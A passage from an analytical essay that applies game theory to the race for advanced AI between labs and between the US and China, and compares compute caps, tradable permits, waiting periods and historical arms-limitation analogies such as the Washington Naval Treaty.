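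Researchers could use share prices to estimate the product of κ and π, on which the hurdle depends. With Gan's baseline numbers, an unexpected one-month delay at one of three evenly matched labs should cut that lab's value by about 2.5 per cent through worse odds of winning and raise each rival's value by about 1.25 per cent. A delay that hit all three equally should have neither effect. In the 25 per cent scenario, the loss from worse odds would be only about 0.3 per cent. Once more of the labs are publicly traded, researchers could look for these movements with the method economists used after Three Mile Island. They would need many such delays, because share prices often move by more than 2.5 per cent for other reasons.

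Labs' reactions to one another are a third source of evidence. In the model, a lab's best speed depends on its rivals' speeds only through the prize, because the total hazard is the sum of the hazards each lab creates. A lab that changes its plans after a rival's surprise release is therefore behaving as if it were in a contest. A lab that doesn't react might still be in one, because with Gan's baseline numbers a small change in one rival's speed doesn't change the others' best speeds.

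This kind of evidence would describe the contest as it is now, but in Gan's model the prize goes to whoever leads at the end of the takeoff period. Labs' internal forecasts of the value of a month's lead at that point would be closer to the κ that drives their decisions, even if the forecasts turned out to be wrong.

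## Does the race between states fit the same model?

Like the race between labs, the race between the United States and China combines shared danger with rivalry for rank, but in different proportions. A government has more reason than a company to care about rank, because its security depends on its strength relative to its rivals. It also has more reason to fear a catastrophe, which would kill its own citizens. In the formal models of this race, either motive can be stronger, depending on how dangerous leaders think the technology is and how much they expect to gain by being first.

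### Why rank matters more to states

Scholars of international relations distinguish between absolute gains, meaning how much better off a state becomes, and relative gains, meaning how much better off it becomes than its rivals. A company offered a deal that brings it $10 million and a competitor $30 million will often sign, since the competitor can't use the extra $20 million to invade it. A state might refuse a similar deal because the other side could spend the difference on weapons. A simple way to write this is

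value of a deal = own gain − k × (rival's gain − own gain)

where k is how much the state worries about falling behind. If k is 0, the deal is worth 10. If k is 1, it is worth 10 − 20 = −10, and the state turns it down.

Much of AI's value to armies and spy agencies is relative in this way. An AI system that finds software flaws helps a spy agency break into a rival's networks, but much less once the rival has an equally good system for finding and fixing those flaws. Losing the race also does more harm to a state than to a lab. A lab that falls behind can sell cheaper models, rent out its computers, merge or close, and its investors lose at most what they put in. A state that falls behind still has the same rivals, and there are no police to protect it from them.

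The formula also shows that the more weight a government gives to rank, the less a shared danger restrains it. A catastrophe that ruined both countries equally would leave the gap between them unchanged, so a government that cared only about the gap would ignore the danger completely, though no government is that extreme.

Coming first might bring a state less than its leaders expect. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, examined what would follow if either country built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks. It concluded that building AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth, weapons and influence, and might not always succeed. A rival with nuclear weapons could still retaliate, unless AI let the leading country find and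 disable all of them.

Governments count more of the damage from a catastrophe than labs do. A lab's shareholders might think mainly of their own losses, while a government would also consider its citizens' deaths, which in a disaster that killed everyone would number about 340 million for the US and 1.4 billion for China. But either government would leave out more than four fifths of the victims if it cared equally about each of its citizens and about nobody else.

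### How danger changes the game

People who say that America must race because China will are usually describing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The race fits that description only if the danger is small enough relative to the benefit of winning.

Suppose two states each decide whether to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. If neither builds it, each scores 0. If the first system built is safe, the state that built it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If that system causes a disaster, both lose 40. A state that builds alone is certain to finish first, and if both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. The probability of disaster depends only on the first system.

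| A state's average score | 10% chance of disaster | 30% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | 5 | −5 |
| Its rival builds alone | −13 | −19 |
| Both build | −4 | −12 |

With a 10 per cent chance of disaster, building alone is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. A state then does better by building whether its rival holds back (5 instead of 0) or builds (−4 instead of −13). Both states therefore build and end up worse off than if neither had, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

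With a 30 per cent chance, building alone is worth −5, so a state that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too. If it expects the rival to build, it should also build, because building is then worth −12 and holding back −19. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts. The game has two stable outcomes, one in which both states hold back and one in which both build.

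The game changes at the point where building alone is worth exactly nothing. If G is the gain from winning and D is the loss from disaster, that happens when the chance of disaster is

G / (G + D)

Here the threshold is 10/50, or 20 per cent. If winning were worth only 4, the threshold would fall to 9 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance of disaster would be enough to make mutual restraint stable. For someone who thinks disaster is a hundred times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is about 1 per cent.

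The loss from coming second doesn't appear in this formula, though leaders often give it as their reason for racing. It does affect how much a state must trust its rival before holding back. With a 30 per cent chance of disaster, a state should hold back if it is at least 58 per cent sure that its rival will. If the loss from coming second were 50 instead of 10, it would need to be 81 per cent sure. If the chance of disaster were 22 per cent, just past the threshold, it would need to be 89 per cent sure even with a loss of only 10.

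The game also assumes that a second project adds no danger. If each project instead had its own 30 per cent chance of causing disaster, two projects together would have a 51 per cent chance. Building in response to a rival would then score −20.4 and holding back −19, and holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did. The total number of projects would matter, as the total number of animals does on Hardin's pasture, and a state would have a reason to hold back even if its rival did not. A great enough fear of defeat could still outweigh that reason. If coming second scored −50, for example, the state would again do better to build.

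### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

At RAND, an American research organisation, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, found a similar dividing line. In their model, two countries each choose a baseline programme or an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. Exactly one country reaches AGI first and receives A, while the other receives B from using the technology later. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c, which covers loss of control, new weapons and war between great powers. A baseline country has a chance x, below one half, of beating an accelerating one. Accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does if

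(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is the positional part of the race. It is the increase in a country's chance of winning from accelerating, multiplied by how much better it is to come first than second. The right side is the shared hazard.

For example, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 25 per cent, which makes the left side 20. If c is 10, each country gets 60 when both stay at baseline, but either could get 70 by accelerating alone. Both therefore accelerate, and each gets 50. If c is 30, accelerating alone brings only 50, so mutual restraint is stable. Despite its title, the RAND report describes a prisoner's dilemma only for countries that think the prize for coming first outweighs the danger.

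The model depends heavily on the assumption that the cost c is all or nothing, so once one country accelerates, the other adds no danger by joining in. A country in this model therefore always wants to accelerate if it expects its rival to. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one, or if the two governments saw the risks differently.

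They also let the countries invest repeatedly, with some chance that AGI arrives in each round. Until it does, each programme earns interim returns. In the example with c at 10, a country gains 10 by accelerating alone if AGI arrives. Suppose each round is a year and each country must stick to one strategy. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, restraint is stable as long as a baseline programme earns at least 1.1 more a year than an accelerated one. If the chance is 50 per cent, the difference must be at least 10 a year. Restraint is therefore harder to maintain as AGI gets closer, which is also when the danger is likely to be greatest.

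### Sabotage

A state can also improve its rank by holding its rival back. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts with a one-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation brings the most economic growth, but sabotage is each country's best choice whatever the other does, so they sabotage each other. Root then adds repeated rounds, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs, and each makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of the technology. As in the other games, the result depends on whether the payoffs include a large enough shared hazard.

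*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states could keep the peace through a form of deterrence modelled on nuclear deterrence, in which rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance. If every state expected this, none would make the bid, and no sabotage would be needed.

That requires states to recognise such a bid in time. A missile launch is easy to detect, but CNAS warns that AGI might arrive gradually and out of sight. A government that can't tell how close its rival is to AGI could attack too early or unnecessarily. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

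### A pause out of self-interest

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence say that no state would keep to one, because each would gain by breaking it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a state could want a moratorium for selfish reasons. In their model, a state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if it loses safely and −C if anyone loses control of superintelligence. W is the winner's advantage and equals 1 when the winner takes everything. The chance of losing control is 15 per cent if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

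The chance of winning follows Hirshleifer's difference form, so what matters is how far one state is ahead of the other. Racing while the rival pauses gives a state a boost, b. A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

C > W × (1 − P) × (1 − e^(−b)) / 0.15 − 1

where P is its chance of winning if both pause. In the authors' main case, W is 1 and b is 1.5, which means that racing alone would raise an evenly matched state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent.

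For two evenly matched states, this means both race if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. If the winner's advantage falls to 0.7, the lower threshold drops from 1.6 to 0.8.

When the states are unequal, the one behind is harder to persuade to pause. Suppose the leader would win 80 per cent of the time if both paused. The other state could raise its own chance from 20 to 53 per cent by racing while the leader paused, so it will join a pause only if C is above 3.1. When C is that high, the leader would pause even if it didn't trust the other state to do the same.

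These thresholds are probably too low. In the model, one of the two states still wins the race safely during a mutual pause, so the pause is more like careful development than a moratorium. If nobody could build superintelligence during the pause, and each state valued that outcome no more than losing safely, the threshold for evenly matched states would be 5.7 instead of 1.6.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see the danger as serious. They cite opinion polls, open letters from researchers and government steps in 2023 and 2024, such as the creation of AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. Most of this evidence comes from Western countries, and little of it shows how Chinese leaders see the danger. Two of the paper's seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists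 agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

### What the two governments have done

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. According to the White House fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed on a channel for communicating about "SI incidents". Donald Trump dislikes the term "AI" and wants to replace it, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains, so the dialogue's name doesn't mean that the talks are limited to AI beyond human ability. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports the same two steps but calls the subject AI.

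Before the summit, officials had discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other early about threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

A hotline could let one government tell the other that a runaway AI system was an accident and not an attack. That would reduce a danger to both without changing which of them leads. So would keeping the models away from "nonstate actors", a goal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set for the talks in May, according to Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*. Even then, Bessent insisted that America was "the undisputed leader", Semafor reported. The September announcements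 do not limit how fast either country may develop AI. So far, the two governments have cooperated on shared dangers where doing so does not affect which of them is ahead.

Both governments also reacted badly when American labs called for a slowdown that month. TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*, which shares its title with the lab employees' letter, reports that Trump refused because China would catch up, and that he said "whoever wins AI, wins". Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused the labs of "fearmongering", and Beijing described their calls as part of a Cold War playbook.

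China's reply doesn't show that it would refuse an equal limit. Amodei had warned in his essay that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger" to the world, and his plan left a global agreement until last. Beijing could have seen this as an attempt to make American leadership permanent.

US export controls are stronger evidence of a rivalry for rank. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. The controls cost American companies sales and don't slow American labs. A government mainly worried about the total danger would want limits at home as well. The controls might reduce that danger by slowing Chinese developers, but the US government defends its AI policy mostly as a way to stay ahead.

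In Roussel and colleagues' model, controls like these have mixed effects. A larger American lead would make it easier for the United States to pause without trusting China. But a disaster would also have to be more harmful before China would agree to join. That threshold rises from 1.6 when the two states are evenly matched to 3.1 when the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning.

American policy on chips has not been entirely consistent. According to Fudan University, the United States appeared to play down the issue at the leaders' summit in Beijing in May, for which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joined Trump's plane during a refuelling stop in Alaska. By July, Asia Times reported, Chinese commentators expected tighter controls. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) advised both sides to keep export controls out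 of the safety talks and discuss narrow technical risks instead. That would make the talks easier but leave out one of the main ways the two countries compete for rank.

### Is China racing for the same prize?

Chinese companies are clearly interested in very advanced AI. Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan, backed by more than $53 billion, to reach superintelligence. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, says lab leaders in both countries are speaking more openly about preparing for AGI.

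The Chinese government's aims are harder to read. CNAS looked at the evidence in four ways and concluded that China's approach was a messy mixture. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it isn't the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and it might never be. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that China may care more about getting AI into wide use, while the United States concentrates on building the best models. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, which would fit that strategy.

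If China does care less about being first, its A − B is smaller, but the race may still happen because one government that believes in it is enough to start it. Suppose that in the RAND example c, the harm from the danger, is 15, and that coming first is worth 80 more than coming second to the United States but only 40 more to China. Accelerating is worth 20 to the United States before subtracting c, so it accelerates whatever China does. For China the figure is 10, which is less than c, so it would prefer to hold back if the United States did. Since the United States won't, China does better by accelerating too.

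Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, points out that people can race even when racing isn't in their interest, just as champions could play chess at a tournament where all the prizes were for checkers. In her main analogy, rival cities hurry to pull wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers, so seeing another city pull one in is a poor reason to do the same.

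Grace's argument matters most when leaders use the race to justify putting other people at risk, or to dismiss attempts at coordination as hopeless. An American president who assumes that China will never slow down has no reason to offer a deal. China then sees an America that won't slow down, so each government's conduct confirms what the other believed.

The two leaders also differ in what they say about the danger. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has taken the more measured view that it must develop under human control. If Trump believes what he says, he is playing the low-danger version of the game, in which racing is the right choice. Xi's remark fits either version. Public statements are weak evidence of what either man would do if his advisers told him disaster was likely.

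### How states differ from labs

Gan's racing hurdle gives a rough way to compare the race between states with the race between labs. The hurdle is the share of the hazard that a month's delay must remove before a racing lab will accept the delay. For two states in a winner-takes-all race, if they are as sensitive to a lead as Gan's labs, it is 8.0 per cent a month. That is close to the 8.3 per cent for three labs whose prize is half of what they stand to gain together. Having two competitors instead of three halves the part that comes from the hazard externality, from 0.50 to 0.25 percentage points, but the larger prize keeps the contest's part at 7.5. If AGI proved hard to turn into power, and the prize were only a quarter of what the two states stood to gain together, the hurdle would be 2.4 per cent.

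Nobody has measured these quantities for states, so the numbers only illustrate the balance. Rivalry for rank probably explains more of the race between states than of the race between labs, as long as leaders believe that AI will decide which state is stronger. This belief is more open to doubt than the labs' belief that better models earn money, because labs can check theirs against their sales, while governments will not learn what a lead in AGI is worth until one of them has it.

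The two races also affect each other. Labs that want a common limit need a government to impose it, and a government can fine a lab or make it pay for the harm it causes. No authority can do the same to the United States or China. When Trump refuses, because of China, to slow American labs, the rivalry between states also blocks the most direct remedy for the danger the labs share.

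## What would caps and compute limits do under each model?

If every rival obeys a cap, all of them are better off in both a commons and a positional race. The two cases differ once somebody escapes the cap or finds a way around it.

In the earlier pasture example, a quota of two animals instead of three raises each herdsman's payoff from 9 to 12. In the contest for a prize of 12, each of the three rivals spends 2.67 without a cap. A cap that halves their spending still leaves each with a one-in-three chance of winning and doubles the average net gain from 1.33 to 2.67.

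The table shows what happens if one of the three ignores the cap and does whatever suits him best.

| Payoff to each player | Commons | Contest |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 9 | 1.33 |
| Everyone obeys the cap | 12 | 2.67 |
| One escapes: the escaper | 16 | 3.35 |
| One escapes: each of the others | 8 | 1.50 |

On the pasture, the herdsmen who obey the quota do worse than if there had been no quota. Each animal they remove leaves more grass, and the best response for the herdsman who escapes the quota is to fill half the space they free. When the other two go from three animals each to two, he goes from three to four. The herd shrinks only from nine to eight, so each animal yields 4 instead of 3, and each obedient herdsman's total yield falls from 9 to 8.

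In the contest, the escaper raises his spending only slightly, from 2.67 to 2.99, because it is cheap to beat rivals who spend little. His chance of winning rises to 53 per cent, and each rival's falls to 24 per cent. Each rival loses 1.17 in expected winnings but saves 1.33 in spending, and so ends up slightly better off than with no cap.

That result depends on the cap being mild. If the cap were 0.1 instead of 1.33, an escaper would win 87 per cent of the time and net 9.1. The others would get 0.67 each, half of what they would get without a cap. A tighter cap saves more if everyone obeys it, but it also makes cheating more rewarding.

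It also depends on lower spenders having some chance of winning. If whoever spends the most is certain to win, a rival that escapes the cap needs to spend only a little more than 1.33 and nets almost 10.67. The other two have no chance and lose the 1.33 they each spent. Without a cap, rivals in such a contest break even on average, so the two that obey would be worse off than with no rule. A state that thinks the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest is in roughly this position.

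In the mixed race, each unit of speed also adds 1/24 to the chance of catastrophe, so a cap brings both kinds of benefit. If all three labs halve their speed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 22 to 11 per cent. If one lab escapes the cap, the chance falls to 16 per cent, which is still about half the reduction.

In the commons, a cap can also be too tight. If each herdsman may keep only one animal, each gets 9, the same as with no quota. This can't happen in the pure contest, because the effort produces nothing of value. AI research does produce things of value, so whoever caps it has to estimate how much is too much, as fishery managers do.

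### Tradable permits

Governments often let companies trade their shares of a cap. If a regulator issues six grazing permits, each for one cow, and one herdsman's cows put on more weight from the same grass, he can buy a permit from a neighbour and both men gain. The pasture still carries six animals, so the trade harms nobody. Tradable permits suit any problem in which only the total matters.

In a contest, a lab can also buy permits to improve its rank. If each lab's chance of winning is proportional to its effort, this does little harm to other labs, since a trade between two labs leaves a third lab's chance unchanged. It harms them when chances rise more than proportionally with effort. Suppose labs A, B and C hold permits for 1.33 units each, and their chances are proportional to the square of their effort. If A buys half of B's permits, A's chance of winning rises from 33 to 64 per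 cent. C's chance falls to 29 per cent, though it took no part in the deal. C then has a reason to buy permits too, and the labs could end up spending on permits what the cap had saved them.

The cap on total effort would still hold, so permits would still limit the shared danger. But they would not stop the fight for first place, and the richest lab could buy enough permits to gain a lead that no rival was allowed to match. A government worried about both problems could give each lab its own limit and forbid trading. Similarly, the five members of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 promised not to sell or give warships to any foreign navy.

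### Limiting research compute

A cap on AI also has to limit something measurable, and compute is easier to measure than speed or danger. But in Gan's model, halving research compute lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 months to 22.1 months.

The table shows what a cap on every lab's research share would do. The times for the 10 and 5 per cent caps follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

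| Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (racing) | 18 months | 75% |
| 25% | 22 months | 66% |
| 10% | 28 months | 52% |
| 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| 5% | 33 months | 40% |

If governments would accept no more than 12 months of delay, the best common rule is a share of 7.7 per cent. Labs would give up 85 per cent of their research compute, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 per cent. Starting from a slower takeoff of 36 months lowers that chance only to 43 per cent. Gan's unrestricted common rule lowers it to 6 per cent, but most of that benefit comes from delays that few governments would tolerate.

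Limiting the growth of total compute would have a larger effect. By Gan's equations, if every lab's compute stayed at its starting level and half of it still went to research, the takeoff period would last about 32 months. That is a delay of almost 14 months, compared with 4 months from halving the research share. But stopping growth would also leave customers with far less compute.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the fraction of compute that labs spend on capabilities research. In their illustration, a lab spends 64 per cent of its compute on this research and 19 per cent on customers. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (when AI rapidly improves itself) by a year. Gan's formula gives about nine months for a cut from 64 to 15 per cent. The two figures are not independent, since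 Gan took the main features of the scenario from the AI Futures Project, which published Larsen and Dean's proposal. Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up something more durable.

Safety research could also get more compute without any cut to capabilities research. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), models a regulator that limits both how much service customers lose and how long any advance can be delayed. Under those limits, moving compute from customers to safety research, most of it early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered it by less than one additional percentage point.

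This apparent argument against capping research at all assumes that labs don't respond by racing harder. In the paper on racing labs, Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of compute and lets the labs choose how to use the rest. They increase capabilities research from 50 to 75 per cent, leaving nothing for customers, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 per cent. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, it falls to 4 per cent. A minimum safety share therefore works much better when combined with a limit on speed, at least if the public will accept a long delay.

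### When less compute makes AI more dangerous

A limit on a lab's total compute leaves it with less for safety as well as for speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how companies would respond to such a limit. Each firm in the model divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but slows the firm down.

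If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of those resources into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it comes. The model also has a critical number of firms, above which a firm can expect AGI's arrival to harm rather than benefit it, but races anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that this is because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

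Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if the number of firms is below the critical number, and more dangerous if it is above. A compute limit has the opposite effects, so with only a few firms it would delay AGI but increase the risk when it arrived.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that winning safely is worth 10 to a firm, a catastrophe is worth −10 to every firm, and the chance of catastrophe equals the fraction of its compute that the winner put into speed. Firms discount the future at 5 per cent a year. A firm that put all its compute into speed would take ten years on average to reach AGI if compute were scarce, and two years if it had five times as much.

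| Number of firms | Fraction put into speed, little compute | Fraction put into speed, five times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 21% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 26% | 27% |

With two firms, AGI is worth having on average, so firms with little compute rush to get it sooner. Extra compute makes AGI arrive soon anyway, which lets them put more effort into safety. With four firms, each is more likely to suffer from a rival's AGI than to gain from its own, so firms with little compute have some reason to delay it. Extra compute makes AGI arrive soon whatever any one firm does, so each concentrates on winning. The critical number in this example is three firms, where extra compute makes no difference to safety.

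The changes are small here, and nobody knows how large they would be for real labs or which side of the critical number the labs are on. Lab leaders who expect AGI to go well would behave as if they were below that number, where a limit on total compute can backfire. A cap like Larsen and Dean's largely avoids this problem because it restricts capabilities research but not safety research. In Gan's model, delay also gives safety researchers more time to learn, which could outweigh a somewhat smaller budget.

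UChicago Harris reports that Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so they have room for safety. That advice depends on the assumption that more firms make the race worse. An earlier model by Polborn (2025), one of the three economists, has the opposite result. Two competitors are enough to create the danger, but additional ones make everyone less reckless. In that model, the most reckless player alone determines how far the others can go, so a cap that restrained only that player might remove much of the danger.

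### What rivals do with the effort they save

A rival that wants to win will move its effort to whatever the rules don't limit. The Washington Naval Treaty is the classic case. It limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. Each country kept its rank, and all saved the cost of the battleships they had planned.

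The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit the number of cruisers. The navies soon started building cruisers up to that size. In 1930, the London Naval Treaty capped these heavy cruisers at 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. Japan then built four Mogami-class ships that counted as light cruisers because they carried smaller guns, but it designed them to take 8-inch guns later. In 1934 it gave notice that it was leaving the treaty system, and it fitted the bigger guns after the limits expired.

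The battleship cap still reduced the total build-up. Even at the full 18 ships, American heavy cruisers came to about 180,000 tons, roughly a third of the country's battleship allowance. But the cap also pushed navies towards a newer weapon, the aircraft carrier, by letting them convert unfinished battleships and battlecruisers. Two of the carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, Akagi and Kaga, were built this way. Navies would probably have built carriers anyway, though perhaps not so soon or so large.

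Formula One is closer to the AI race in one respect, because it limits computing. Teams use wind tunnels and computer simulations of airflow to design their cars, and the sport's governing body, the FIA, rations both. Since 2022 the previous season's champions have received 70 per cent of a standard allowance. Each lower place adds 5 percentage points, up to 115 per cent for the team in tenth.

The FIA also capped spending at $145 million per team in 2021, $140 million in 2022 and $135 million in 2023, before adjustments for inflation and extra races. The biggest teams had reportedly been spending more than $400 million a year. The cap excluded drivers' pay, the three highest-paid staff, marketing and engine development, so teams could still compete freely for star drivers and senior engineers. Several teams had sister companies that designed road cars or racing yachts, and in 2023 the FIA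 acted to stop teams from bringing in know-how those companies had developed outside the cap.

In the spending cap's first year, one team, Red Bull, exceeded it by about £1.9 million, or 1.6 per cent. The FIA fined Red Bull $7 million and cut its aerodynamic testing by a further 10 per cent for a year. Red Bull won 21 of the 22 races in 2023. By 2024 the field was much closer, with four teams winning at least four races each. The sliding scale may have helped, but the rules for the cars had also been stable for three years, which gives slower teams time to catch up.

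A government could copy Formula One's sliding scale and give the leading AI lab a smaller research allowance than its rivals. That would make first place less valuable, but it would also help more labs reach the frontier. Formula One wants a close race because spectators enjoy it, whereas in Gan's model having more labs at the frontier increases the danger.

An AI lab could evade a compute cap in similar ways. Dean and Larsen list several on their website for the proposal, and are especially concerned about labs using computers outside the company and labelling capabilities research as something else. For example, a lab could classify an experiment as safety work because it makes the model better at following instructions, even though customers would also pay for that improvement. Larsen and Dean therefore count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also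 improves safety. This rule closes the loophole but discourages some useful safety work.

### Better algorithms

Research quality is the most important factor that a compute cap leaves unrestricted. If a lab finds a training method that needs half as much compute, the same cap allows it twice as much progress. Rules can't limit good judgment either, so a Formula One team gains in the same way by choosing its simulations well.

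How much this weakens a cap depends on whether researchers can find better methods without large experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes they can't. In its model, algorithmic progress comes from experiments that use compute, so if compute grows half as fast, so does the length of the tasks AI can complete. This assumption, which the paper acknowledges is contestable, rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself rapidly without more chips.

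Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which both inputs matter:

software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If a lab loses half its research compute and keeps the same labour, progress falls to 73 per cent of its former pace, close to the 71 per cent that Gan's equations give. But AI agents now do much of the labour, and they run on compute too. If the cap also halves the number of agents, and they do nearly all of the work, progress falls to 50 per cent. A cap on research compute therefore slows progress more as AI takes over research, provided it covers the chips the agents run on, as Larsen and Dean's definition does.

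*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on all research compute and keeps a limit on the size of single training runs only as a backstop, because the limit on single runs would be much easier to get around. A lab could put the spare compute into experiments and better data.

A cap could also lead to a burst of progress when it ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that this happens only if the limit disappears suddenly or a lab evades it, and if progress can then largely catch up to where it would have been without the limit. Both conditions held for the Mogami cruisers, because the limit expired and Japan had built the ships to take bigger guns. A lab that kept buying chips during a cap would also be ready to catch up. Under Larsen and Dean's plan, those chips would serve customers in the meantime, and a lab could move them back to research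 in days. A government that wanted to avoid a burst would have to lift the cap gradually or limit the chips as well.

### Amodei's speed limit

In November 2026 Amodei proposed a different kind of limit, aimed at AI that improves itself. A lab that finished a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait before using it to improve future models. He suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen substantially. The rule would cap how quickly one generation of AI can help build the next, which a limit on compute does only indirectly.

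Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effect of the wait using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. If the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and AI that beats top experts in every field by about 3.5 to 5 months. Halving research compute in Gan's model causes about the same delay and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 66 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two limits slow different stages of the takeoff.

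Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, as an experiment. Lifland expects this to delay the same two milestones by about 2 and 4 weeks if Anthropic keeps the wait throughout the takeoff. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach dangerous capabilities, in which case the waits would add at most 12 weeks in total.

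The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 to competitive pressure. Gan's contest formula suggests how strong that pressure could be. If one of three evenly matched labs arrived four weeks late, its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33 to 32 per cent, and if it arrived 3.5 to 5 months late, to between 26 and 28 per cent. If all three waited, no lab's chance would change. Gan guessed the figure for contest sensitivity, but the pattern fits a company that wants a long wait for everybody and will accept only a short one if it waits alone.

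Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times reports that this let it move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The postponement does very little to slow progress, because research continues in the meantime. In Lifland's model, it delays dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The repairs may still have made the postponement worthwhile.

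Labs could get around a waiting period too. The rule covers models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a lab could improve its models in many small steps, none of which counts as significant. It could also give the older model more compute during the wait. If the rule covered only a lab's own use, the lab could sell a new model on the first day, and a rival could use it for research before the lab was allowed to.

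Even a waiting period that applied to every lab might change the labs' ranking. A lab that depends heavily on AI for its research would lose more than one that depends mainly on people. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, so Anthropic may have more to lose from its own proposal than some of its rivals. METR attributed about 80 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli puts AI's share at under half after accounting for growth in research compute. If he is right, a waiting period would slow Anthropic less than METR's figures suggest, and a cap on research compute would slow it more.

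The forum users elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate compute caps as similar to waiting periods or slightly better. Political feasibility aside, they would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a wait keeps working over the longer term. Each would also close some of the other's gaps. A lab that put more compute into its older model during a wait would run into the cap, and a lab that found a much more efficient training method under the cap would still have to wait before the resulting model could help build the next one.

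## What would taxes, liability and sharing the prize do under each model?

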